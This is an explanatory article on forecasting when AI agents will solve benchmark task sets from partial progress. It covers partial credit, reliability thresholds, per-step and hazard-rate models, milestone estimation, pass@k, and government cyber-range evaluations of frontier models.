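# Forecasting when AI agents will solve a set of tasks from their partial progress

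## What counts as partial progress on a task set

An AI agent is a language model (a program that produces text) running in a loop with tools. At each step, it issues a command, reads the result and chooses what to do next. Researchers test agents on task sets, usually called benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a scoring rule. Agents usually fail most tasks in a new set, but they finish a few and get part of the way through others. Forecasters use that partial progress, together with the scores of earlier models, to estimate when an agent will solve the whole set. Their estimate depends heavily on what they count as progress and what they mean by "solve".

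### Agents, scaffolds and scoring

A language model can only produce text by itself. It runs inside software called a scaffold (many authors write "harness"), which gives the model its instructions and the history of the run, carries out the commands it proposes, keeps files and notes between steps, and ends the run. A score on a task set therefore measures the model and scaffold together. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined four general-purpose scaffolds with four models on six task sets, and the ranking of the scaffolds varied with both the model and the task set.

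After each attempt, a grader, usually a program, checks the outcome. In an example from Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent ends its run by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the test database holds a reservation. Most task sets then score the outcome as pass or fail. On SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software faults, a repair passes only if it fixes the failing tests and breaks none of the others.

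One reason for scoring all or nothing is that half-finished work is often worthless or harmful. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduces 507 business tasks, such as refunds, changed bookings and insurance claims, and scores each as the product V = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ, where each check c equals 1 or 0, so a single failed check makes the whole score 0. That seems right for an agent that refunds the correct order but also alters a stranger's account. The other reason is that grading takes a lot of work to set up. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) points out that almost every agent task set relies on an answer key for each task, such as a reference solution or an expected end state, and that the key gives only a pass or fail. Even for pass-or-fail grading, the builders of OSWorld, a set of desktop computer tasks,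 reported spending twice as much effort per task on the checker as on the task itself.

The solve rate is the share of attempts that complete a task in full, so it counts all failed attempts the same. Anthropic describes a support agent that identifies the customer's problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund, and argues that this agent is meaningfully better than one that fails immediately. Partial credit captures the difference by scoring how much of an unfinished task the agent completed.

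### Four kinds of partial progress

To distinguish the kinds of partial progress, suppose a set has ten tasks of ten steps each. An older model and one released a year later each try every task four times in the same scaffold.

| Task | Older model: attempts solved (of 4) | Older model: average steps in failed attempts (of 10) | Newer model: attempts solved (of 4) | Newer model: average steps in failed attempts (of 10) |
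|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | – | 4 | – |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 | – |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 8 |
| 4 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 8 |
| 6 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| 7 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 8 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 9 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Solve rate | 8 of 40 (20%) | | 18 of 40 (45%) | |

Partial progress includes the steps completed inside a failed attempt. The newer model never finished task 9, but it completed an average of six of the ten steps. Counting every step in all forty attempts gives the older model 55% partial credit and the newer one 78%, far above their solve rates. Real task sets have the same gap. In *MacAgentBench* (2026), which covers work on a Mac desktop, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 48.6% of the tasks that span several applications and scored 64.1% with partial credit. Two weaker models each solved 1.4% but earned partial credit of 12.9% and 8.9%. Partial credit is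 useful to forecasters mainly because it can separate models that hardly ever succeed.

However, partial scores depend on the counting rule, so 60% on one task set is barely comparable to 60% on another. *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a set of web tasks, uses the unweighted share of checks passed, but a check fails automatically if the agent failed one of its prerequisites. *Bank-World* (2026), on banking work, sets the score to zero if the agent misses any mandatory requirement. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) defines several measures over milestones, the checkpoints inside a task. If a task has two milestones of five steps each and an agent gets four steps right in both, the strictest partial measure gives 0 because it credits only complete milestones, while a looser one gives 80% because it averages the fraction done of each. Some checks in *MacAgentBench* confirm that the agent left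 existing files alone, so even a model and scaffold that solve no tasks get a few points.

**Success on some attempts but not others.** Language models' output is partly random, so the same agent can solve a task once and fail it the next time, as the newer model does on task 4. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated company networks. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on one network in 6 of 10 attempts, and an attack on a second network, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. Researchers often summarise such results as pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

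Solve rates estimated from a few attempts are imprecise. On task 9, the older model succeeded once and the newer one failed all four attempts. This is weak evidence that the newer model is worse, because an agent with a true solve rate of 25% would fail four attempts in a row about 32% of the time (0.75⁴).

**An agent may solve some tasks but not others.** The newer model always solves tasks 1 and 2 and never solves task 9. An agent that solved each task 45% of the time would have the same average, but it would call for a different forecast because it can already do every task and only needs to become more consistent. Uneven success rates are common. Li and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 68.6% of its attempts at retail tasks and 8.3% of its attempts at car insurance tasks. Models also differ in which tasks they fail. The top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified each solve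 between 76% and 80% of the tasks, but Dong and colleagues calculate that together they solve 91%.

One form of partial progress is a newer model scoring higher than an older one. In the table, the solve rate rises from 20% to 45% in a year. On the business tasks of Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 32.1% and its successor Opus 5 averaged 66.5%. But GPT-6 Astra scored 58.3% on the same tasks, below the 65.4% of the older GPT-5.4. Comparable pairs of results are also scarce. Dong and colleagues examined 57 documents in which seven laboratories announced their flagship models. In a typical document, only a third of the agent results used the same task set, version, subset and scaffold as the laboratory's previous flagship.

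Of these kinds of partial progress, only the change between models is measured over time. Completed steps, occasional successes and solved tasks describe one model at one moment. They can indicate how close an agent is to solving the whole set, but a forecaster also needs some rate of improvement to estimate a date.

### What "solved" can mean

On the loosest definition, a set is solved once every task has been completed at least once by any model. The invented set already meets that standard, because the newer model has solved nine tasks and the older model happened to solve the other, task 9. If the standard is a mean solve rate of 50%, the newer model is two successes short in its 40 attempts. A mean of 90% would require 36 successes. If an agent must complete every task reliably, say in four attempts out of four, the newer model has done so on two of the ten tasks.

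If the solve rate keeps rising by 25 percentage points a year, it will reach 50% in about two and a half months, 90% in 1.8 years, and 100% in 2.2 years. The same forty attempts therefore support answers ranging from today to more than two years from now, depending on what counts as solving the set. A linear forecast is probably too optimistic near 100%, where, as Anthropic notes, progress slows because only the hardest tasks remain. Four successes in a row are also weak evidence of reliability, since an agent that solves a task 90% of the time will succeed four times in a row 66% of the time.

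Agents also don't always meet the definitions in this order. An agent that always solves nine of the ten tasks has a mean success rate of 90%, even if no model can solve the tenth. Conversely, an agent that solves every task in one of four attempts meets the loosest definition with a mean of only 25%.

Real results vary just as widely. Li and colleagues gave each model twenty attempts at each task. Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model with publicly available weights, solved 89% of the tasks at least once, 51.7% on average, and 10.9% on all twenty attempts. Someone asking whether the model can ever do these tasks would call the set nearly finished, but a company that wants to hand the work over to it would not. Claude Opus 5 solved 66.5% on average and 47.5% on all twenty attempts.

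The threshold matters in the same way when forecasters measure progress by task length. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimates that the leading models of 2025 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person roughly 1 to 2.5 hours. At a required 80% success rate, even the most recent of them were largely limited to tasks under an hour. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extrapolates from a recent trend that agents would reach 50% success on week-long tasks around December 2026, but warns that this date does not establish when agents could reliably build and maintain complete software products.

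"Solved" is also different from "saturated". A task set is saturated when models score so high on it that it no longer separates them, which can happen while many tasks remain unsolved. The top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified score within 3.6 percentage points of each other, a statistical tie according to Dong and colleagues, but each still fails at least a fifth of the tasks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) observes that a set can also be so hard that no difference between models appears. Solve rates are most useful to a forecaster when a set's difficulty falls between these extremes.

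### What a forecast has to fix

A forecast has to specify the scaffold as well as the threshold. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, predicted that by January 2026 agents would reach 54% on SWE-bench Verified with a basic scaffold and 87% with an optimised one. It predicted that they would reach 90% around March 2026 with the optimised scaffold and January 2028 with the basic one. The 22-month gap comes entirely from elicitation, the effort that testers put into prompts, tools, scaffold and computing budget to bring out what a model can do.

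Reports of partial progress should state the agent's budget as a separate number. In the suite it uses to track trends, AISI limits agents to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per task. This keeps results comparable over the years, but AISI acknowledges that it understates what the models can do. On its simulated networks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and expects performance to keep improving beyond that.

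Forecasts also depend on how scores are graded and when they are reported. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a set of tasks about reproducing the results of scientific papers. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks were impossible to reproduce exactly. After these faults were fixed and the same model was given a freer scaffold, it scored 95%. A forecast of when agents would pass 90% would therefore have come true without any advance in AI. Graders can also be too lenient. Dong and colleagues report that stricter tests on SWE-bench Verified reject 17.7% of the median agent's repairs that had originally passed. METR, a research non-profit, warns on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements may come some time after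 a model's release or not at all, so the outcome of a forecast that resolves on METR's figures depends partly on METR's schedule.

For the invented set, a usable question might be "By what date will a publicly available model reach a mean solve rate of 90% over four attempts per task, as measured by a named evaluator, using a named scaffold and at most five million tokens per attempt?" Without those details, two forecasters who expect the same progress can give dates years apart.

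### Who makes these forecasts

Independent evaluators do much of the measuring. METR, for example, estimates an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task the agent can complete at a given success rate. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a human. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) track abilities that could speed up AI research and report that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

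Laboratories need forecasts because they tie safety measures to levels of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold at models that could fully replace the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, so the date of crossing is hard to forecast from any one task set. In the EU, developers of the most advanced models can sign a voluntary code of practice. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code, signatories estimate when they will have a model above the highest risk tier that their existing models have reached. They may give a range or a probability distribution, and they have to state their assumptions.

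Governments have a more immediate use for the numbers. AISI tracks how fast agents improve at cyberattacks to help governments prepare, and works with bodies such as the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises businesses on defence.

Other forecasters use task sets as evidence of when AI will reach much broader abilities. They have often had to revise their forecasts quickly. By early March, Cotra (2026) judged her January predictions for software engineering much too conservative, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that many tests designed to challenge models for years were saturated within months.

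These forecasters all have to take the same steps if they start from partial progress. They first measure the progress and convert it into a probability that an agent completes whole tasks. They then extrapolate that probability to a date and correct the date for the causes of the remaining failures, such as a missing skill or a broken task. Finally, they combine the estimates from different methods and check the result against known outcomes.

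## From steps completed to whole tasks solved

In the invented set of ten tasks, the newer model never finished task 9, but it completed six of its ten steps on average. A forecaster has to convert that average into a probability of completing all ten. The usual method is to estimate the probability that the agent completes a single step, then multiply the probabilities for all ten steps.

### The product rule

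Suppose an agent has to complete n steps in order. Let r₁ be the probability that it completes the first step, r₂ the probability that it completes the second after completing the first, and so on. Its solve rate is the product

P(solve) = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

An agent that completes the first of two steps in 80% of attempts, and the second in half of those, finishes the task in 40% of attempts. Multiplying the rates is exact as long as each rate covers only the attempts that reached that step. Forecasters rarely know the separate rates, so they often assume a single rate r for all n steps, which gives P(solve) = rⁿ.

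On task 9, the newer model completed a total of 24 steps in four attempts. If each attempt ended at the first step the model could not do, it tried 28 steps and failed 4, so r is 24/28, or about 86%. At that rate, it would complete all ten steps in 21% of attempts. Failing four times is consistent with that estimate, so it doesn't justify setting the probability of solving the task to zero.

Longer tasks require much higher rates. For a task of 32 steps, the length of a simulated cyberattack discussed below, the rule gives:

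| Success rate per step | Solve rate over 32 steps | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 8.7 |
| 95% | 19% | 15.3 |
| 98% | 52% | 23.3 |
| 99% | 72% | 27.2 |

An agent that gets 95% of steps right solves the whole task only about 20% of the time. An error of one percentage point in the per-step success rate r changes this forecast by a factor of about 1.4, since the solve rate is 14% if r is 94% and 27% if r is 96%.

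### Why success can seem to arrive suddenly

If each new model halves the failure rate per step, starting from 20%, successive models will solve a 32-step task 0.1%, 3%, 19%, 44%, 67% and 82% of the time. An evaluator who gives each model ten attempts will probably see no successes from the first two models, about two from the third and four or five from the fourth, even though the improvement per step was steady. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, note that this effect makes the abilities of future agents hard to predict, because a slight fall in the error rate can produce a dramatic rise in whole-task success.

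Researchers had this argument about language models before agents were common. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which small models lacked and larger ones gained with little warning. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the choice of metric. For example, they tested GPT-3 family models on arithmetic. If an answer counted only when every digit was right, just as an agent solves a task only when it completes every step, accuracy stayed near zero and then rose sharply with model size. When they scored the same answers by how many symbols were wrong, performance improved smoothly.

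This is a good reason for forecasters to track step rates, which start to improve well before the first complete solution. But the jump in whole-task success still matters to anyone who needs the task done. Step rates also may not all improve smoothly. If a task needs a skill that the agent lacks entirely, one factor in the product is zero, and the solve rate stays at zero however good the agent becomes at the other steps.

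### The half-life model

Most real tasks don't come divided into steps of equal difficulty. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used human working time instead. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. In statistics, the chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far, is called the hazard rate. With a constant hazard rate, the probability of completing a task of length t is

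P(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

where T₅₀ is the agent's 50% time horizon. T₅₀ works like the half-life of a radioactive isotope. Every additional T₅₀ of task length halves the probability of success, and doubling a task's length squares it. An agent that completes a day's work half the time will complete two days' work a quarter of the time.

The formula also links the time horizons at different success rates. The horizon at rate p is ln(p)/ln(q) times the horizon at rate q, so the 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32 times the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours could do 3.2-hour tasks at 80% reliability, but only nine-minute tasks at 99%.

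Ord's evidence came from METR's measurements on 170 tasks, mostly in software. METR had estimated the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, at 59 minutes for 50% success and 15 minutes for 80%. The half-life model predicts 19 minutes for 80%, which is within the margin of error. Across several models, Ord judged that his curve fitted about as well as METR's, which has two adjustable numbers instead of one, though he had not run a formal comparison. He also noticed that people's success rate falls more slowly than the model predicts, perhaps because people are better at correcting their earlier mistakes. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20% of the time on tasks of twelve hours, where the model would predict 6% or less.

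### Whether the failure rate stays constant

Ord has since changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, concluded that agents probably don't have a half-life, and that they become less likely to fail the further they get. This followed an analysis by Hamilton that allowed the hazard rate to change, using the curve

P(t) = 2^(−(t/T₅₀)^κ)

When κ = 1, this is the half-life model, and when κ is below 1, the hazard rate declines. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Hamilton found a κ of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. A κ of 0.8 instead of 1 is enough to affect a forecast, since it lowers the 80% horizon from 32% to 24% of the 50% horizon and raises success on tasks four times as long as the 50% horizon from 6% to 12%.

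However, Zhao proves that a curve of this kind cannot show that the hazard rate declines within a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same shape. Suppose half the tasks of every length have a half-life of four hours and the other half have a half-life of 15 minutes. Average success is then 45% on one-hour tasks and 36% on two-hour tasks. If all tasks shared one constant hazard rate, success on two-hour tasks would be only 20% (45% squared), so the agent seems to fail less often in the second hour. But its hazard rate is constant on every task, and the average falls only because the agent has already failed most of the hard tasks in the first hour.

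Evidence from September 2026 points in the opposite direction. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) ran nine models on four kinds of artificial task where a program could check every step. A constant rate per step described the results best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Yet in long runs, average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third, and Mittal concludes that the hazard rate rises. The fall in accuracy is weak support for this, because the average seems to include steps taken after an agent's first mistake, and Mittal found that agents rarely recovered from one. Accuracy would then fall along a run even if the chance of a first mistake stayed the same.

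Mittal's results for different task lengths are more informative. In one task, the agent had to follow a hidden chain of links, using a tool to reveal each one. Qwen2.5-72B reached the end of 87% of eight-link chains. If its success rate per link had stayed constant, it would have completed 76% of sixteen-link chains, but it completed only 13%. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 67% to 27%, compared with a predicted 45%. These models were old by 2026, and stronger ones might keep a constant rate for longer, but the results are a reason to be cautious about extrapolating from short tasks to long ones.

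Such a drop could occur because later steps are harder, or because a longer task makes all of its steps harder, including the early ones. Zhao tested the second explanation with chains of simple arithmetic in which each result feeds into the next. A small model, Qwen3-8B, attempted each of 100 chains eight times. When asked for 24 steps, it got them all right in 697 of 800 runs (87%). When asked for 48, it got the same first 24 right in only 573 of 800 (72%). Another model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 percentage points worse on its first 48 steps when the task had 96. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt caused most of the effect on the first model and about half on the second. Later steps were also harder on at least some of the 48-step chains, where failures accumulated faster in the second half.

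Arithmetic without tools is very different from agents' work, so these numbers don't transfer directly. Still, forecasters who apply the product rule across lengths assume that a step keeps the same success rate inside a longer task, and the experiment undermines that assumption. Zhao also reanalysed METR's repeated runs and found no evidence of a declining hazard rate, and some evidence of a rising one in leading models. That result relies on the same assumption, so it remains unsettled whether the hazard rate rises or falls in real agent tasks.

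An agent can make a mistake, notice it and still succeed, so *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats the product rule only as a baseline. It models recovery with three probabilities for each step: that the step introduces an error, that the agent repairs an existing error, and that an existing error ruins the run. If these are 3%, 50% and 5%, the agent has an 88% chance of being free of errors after 32 steps, compared with 38% if it never repairs anything. A new model that makes just as many mistakes but fixes more of them could therefore solve far more tasks, and a forecaster who counted only first mistakes would miss the improvement. However, in a collection of 2,518 runs that the paper cites, agents seldom noticed their mistakes and often never recovered after the first one.

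### The milestone method

So far, the step rates have come from complete attempts, but an evaluator can also measure them one at a time. This is useful when success is rare. The direct way to estimate a solve rate is to run the agent N times and take the share of successes:

P(solve) ≈ (X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N) / N

where X is 1 for a solved attempt and 0 for a failed one. This is Monte Carlo estimation, which approximates a probability by repeating a random process and counting. It is unbiased, meaning that it gives the right answer on average. But an agent with a solve rate of 1% needs 100 attempts on average to produce one success, and it will produce none in 100 attempts 37% of the time. If each attempt lasts hours, the cost soon becomes prohibitive.

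Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two alternatives in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), and Højmark and colleagues tested both. In the milestone method, the evaluator divides the task into milestones that the agent must reach in a fixed order, and estimates

P(solve) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁)

Here P(M₂ | M₁) is the probability of reaching the second milestone from the first. To measure it, the evaluator starts the agent at the first milestone, using either a human-written solution to the earlier part or a copy of one of the agent's own successful runs. The evaluator repeats this for each milestone and multiplies the success rates.

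Measuring each milestone separately makes the estimate more precise. If an agent reaches the first of two milestones 10% of the time, and the second 10% of the time once it has reached the first, its true solve rate is 1%. With 100 complete attempts, the typical error of the estimate is one percentage point, as large as the solve rate itself. With 100 attempts at each milestone, the typical error is about 0.4 points. Both methods use a similar amount of compute if each milestone is half the task. Reliability engineers use a related technique, subset simulation, to estimate the probability of rare failures.

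Højmark and colleagues tried the method on ten tasks, mostly from GAIA, a set of questions that require tools and multi-step reasoning. They chose tasks in which each part depends on the one before, which should favour the method. The agents used GPT-4o, or GPT-3.5-turbo for some of the easier tasks, and submitted their intermediate answers. For each task, the researchers compared 100 complete runs with an estimate from 100 runs per milestone.

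They then scored the complete runs in two ways. Under idealised grading, a run counted as solved only if every intermediate answer and the final answer were correct and in the right order. The true solve rate fell outside the milestone method's 97.5% confidence interval on only one of the ten tasks. Under outcome grading, only the final answer mattered, as is usual in practice. The true rate then fell outside the interval on seven tasks, and the method consistently underestimated it.

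The method underestimates the solve rate because it counts only one route to the solution. If an agent solves a task through the expected milestones in 20% of attempts and in some other way in another 15%, its true solve rate is 35%, but the milestones lead to an estimate of about 20%. Running more attempts only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong number. The problem is probably worse for large, open-ended tasks because they can be solved in more ways. For example, a programmer can fix the faults in a large program in many different orders, and an evaluator who prescribes one order will miss the rest.

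The milestone method may also overestimate how often agents solve whole tasks. When Zhao gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, starting from the correct intermediate result, its failure rate fell back to the level of a short task. The milestone method gives agents the same kind of fresh start if it replaces their own long, messy history with a clean solution to the earlier part. Højmark and colleagues found a net underestimate on their short tasks, but this may not hold for tasks that take an agent many hours.

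### The expert best-of-N method

If an agent never reaches one of the milestones, the product is zero whether the agent is close to success or far from it. For these cases, Phuong and colleagues proposed measuring how much human help the agent needs.

Each time the agent has to act, the model generates N possible continuations, and the evaluator sorts them from the most to the least probable according to the model. A human expert reads down the list and picks the first one that would make progress. The run continues from there, and the evaluator records the position i of the choice. The expert's choice counts as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of information, so the estimated solve rate after k choices is

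P(solve) ≈ 1/(i₁(i₁ + 1)) × 1/(i₂(i₂ + 1)) × … × 1/(iₖ(iₖ + 1))

The first position contributes a factor of 1/2, the second 1/6 and the third 1/12. If the expert picks the first, third and first continuations in a three-step task, the estimate is 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/2 = 1/48, or about 2%.

Højmark and colleagues analyse this as a form of importance sampling, a Monte Carlo technique for rare events. The technique samples from a substitute process in which the event is common, then corrects for the change by giving each sample x the weight p(x)/q(x), its probability under the original process divided by its probability under the substitute. Here the substitute is the expert's selection. But the weight 1/(i(i + 1)) depends only on the position in the list and has no fixed relation to how likely the agent was to make progress by itself.

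The error is easy to see on a trivial step, where almost every continuation would make progress. The agent hardly needs the expert, so the correct weight is close to 1, but the method gives at most 1/2. An agent that was certain to complete 32 such steps would get an estimated solve rate of one in four billion. In the tests, the method underestimated the solve rate on all ten tasks, and its estimates showed so little correlation with the true rates that they could not be used even to rank the tasks by difficulty. The method also takes a lot of expert time, because an expert has to review several continuations at every step.

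GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 are out of date, but the faults come from the formulas and would also affect estimates for newer models. These faults matter most when laboratories want to rule out a dangerous ability, since an underestimate would make a model seem safer than it is. Højmark and colleagues conclude that both methods are too biased to rely on and suggest adapting other techniques for rare events.

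### What step counts predicted on two simulated networks

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has simulated company networks, or cyber ranges, that offer a rare chance to compare step counts with the complete solutions that followed. One range, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack with no active defenders that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to complete the attack. In May, AISI reported more completions by GPT-5.5 and by a newer checkpoint (a later version from the same development process) of Mythos Preview.

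| Model | Average steps (of 32) | Attempts completed | Solve rate implied by the step count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 14% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 3 of 10 | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 3 of 10 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | – | 6 of 10 | – |

The last column uses the same calculation as for task 9. Opus 4.6 completed about 160 steps in ten attempts and failed once in each, a success rate of 94% per step. Over 32 steps, that implies a solve rate of 14%. An agent with that solve rate would fail all ten attempts about 21% of the time, so ten failures are consistent with the prediction. A forecaster who had seen only the Opus 4.6 runs could reasonably have concluded that complete solutions were close, even though the average run got only halfway.

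The failure rate per step then fell from 5.9% for Opus 4.6 to 3.1% for Mythos Preview. Halving it once more would give a solve rate of about 60%, which is what the newer checkpoint achieved. This comparison makes the extrapolation look good, but it was made in hindsight with ten attempts per model. The extrapolation also doesn't predict when each halving will happen. The first took two months and the next about one, and neither interval could be predicted from the step counts for Opus 4.6.

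Mythos Preview completed about 220 steps across its ten attempts, and 96 of those came from the three attempts that finished the task. The seven failed attempts therefore averaged about 18 steps, hardly more than Opus 4.6's average of 16, so most of the rise in the average came from the complete attempts. If every step were equally hard, the failed attempts should have ended earlier, after about 11 steps for Opus 4.6 and 13 for Mythos Preview. It seems more likely that the early steps are fairly easy and that a few hard steps in the middle determine whether an attempt succeeds.

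Agents that average 16 steps can have very different solve rates. One might always complete 16 steps and never the next, while another solves the task in half its attempts and fails immediately in the rest. The forecaster therefore needs to know where each run stopped, though that may not explain why it stopped. GLM-5.2, a model with publicly available weights, kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the AI Security Institute cautions that such a record does not show whether a model lacks the skill for a particular step or the ability to sustain a long plan. A model can also stall because of its token budget.

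The success rate per step on The Last Ones was a poor predictor of results on AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system and has seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, which corresponds to a success rate of 98.4% per step. At that rate, it should have solved Cooling Tower in 89% of attempts. It solved 3 of 10, and the earlier version had not solved it at all. The earlier failures had little to do with industrial equipment, because the model got stuck in the range's ordinary IT systems. Step rates, like partial scores, also depend on what the designers of a task set choose to count.

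By December 2026, newer models had solved Zero Energy, a harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the range. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an infrastructure fault stopped the last. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was defending the network and that a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

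The product rule does not easily explain a jump this large. To go from succeeding in 10% of attempts at a 32-step task to 90%, an agent would have to cut its failure rate per step about twentyfold, from about 7% to 0.3%. A simpler explanation is that GPT-5.6 Sol lacked one or two abilities that every successful attack required, and that its successors had them. In that case, its failed runs should mostly end at the same few steps, and a forecaster could learn more from those steps than from the average number completed.

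## From occasional success to reliable success: repeated attempts and larger budgets

In the invented set of ten tasks, the newer model solved nine at least once, but only 45% of its attempts succeeded. The next model may solve all nine every time, or some of those successes may have been luck. A forecaster therefore has to look at how often the agent solves each task and what it could do with more attempts or a larger budget.

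### Why the average solve rate is not enough

Suppose an agent solves a task with probability p in each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails k attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The pass@k of a whole set is the average over its tasks. Evaluators don't know p, and if they replace it with the observed share of successes, the result is too low on average. Most use an unbiased formula that Chen and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2021:

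pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of attempts and c the number of successes. C(n, k) counts the ways to choose k of the n attempts, and C(n − c, k) counts the choices that contain only failures. On task 4 of the invented set, the newer model succeeded in two of four attempts. The four attempts form six pairs, and only one pair contains two failures, so pass@2 is 5/6, or 83%. Inserting 50% for p would give 75%. The formula only works if k is no larger than n, so an evaluator who made four attempts can't use it to estimate pass@100.

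Three sets with the same solve rate of 10% show how much the average conceals:

| How the 10% arises | pass@10 | pass@100 | pass@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task has a 10% chance | 65% | over 99% | over 99% |
| A tenth of the tasks always succeed and the rest never do | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Chances vary, and two thirds of them are below 10% | 45% | 80% | 93% |

With more attempts, the agent eventually solves every task in the first set but no additional tasks in the second. The forecaster therefore needs each task's solve rate as well as the mean. Even a second attempt at each task helps distinguish the two cases. With 100 tasks in each set, the agent would solve about one task on both attempts in the first set and ten in the second.

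On the business tasks of Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 had an average success rate of 66.5% and solved 47.5% of the tasks twenty times in a row. If it had had the same 66.5% chance on every task, it would have done so on only 0.03% of them. Kimi-K3, a model with publicly available weights, averaged 57.4% but solved only 17.6% of the tasks every time, so many more of its successes came from tasks that it could do only sometimes.

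### Estimating and extrapolating rare successes

If an agent solves a task once in a thousand attempts, a test with ten attempts will almost certainly record a solve rate of zero. To measure such low rates, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, sampled answers until a set number passed, either one or two, and divided that number by the total number of attempts. They stopped after about 100,000 attempts if too few answers had passed. They measured success rates of around 1 in 100,000 in small models, and those rates rose steadily with model size.

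The estimate r/K is the value that makes the observed result most likely, but it is too high on average when r is small. If the true rate is 1% and r is 1, the average estimate is 4.7%, because a lucky pass on an early attempt produces a very high estimate. Using (r − 1)/(K − 1) removes the bias but requires at least two passes. Cost is a larger problem. Small models can produce 100,000 short answers cheaply, but few evaluators could afford even 1,000 agent runs that each last several hours, so most have to extrapolate from fewer attempts.

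Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, found that pass@k often grows regularly enough for this. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of software repairs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the tasks with one attempt and 56% with 250. The researchers described such growth with the curve

log(pass@k) ≈ a × kᵇ

where a and b are negative numbers fitted to the data, so pass@k approaches 100% as k grows. The curve fitted most combinations of model and task set, though it was visibly wrong for some, including one on formal mathematics. It was also no use for the Pythia family of models on programming contests, where 10,000 attempts per problem produced no success at all.

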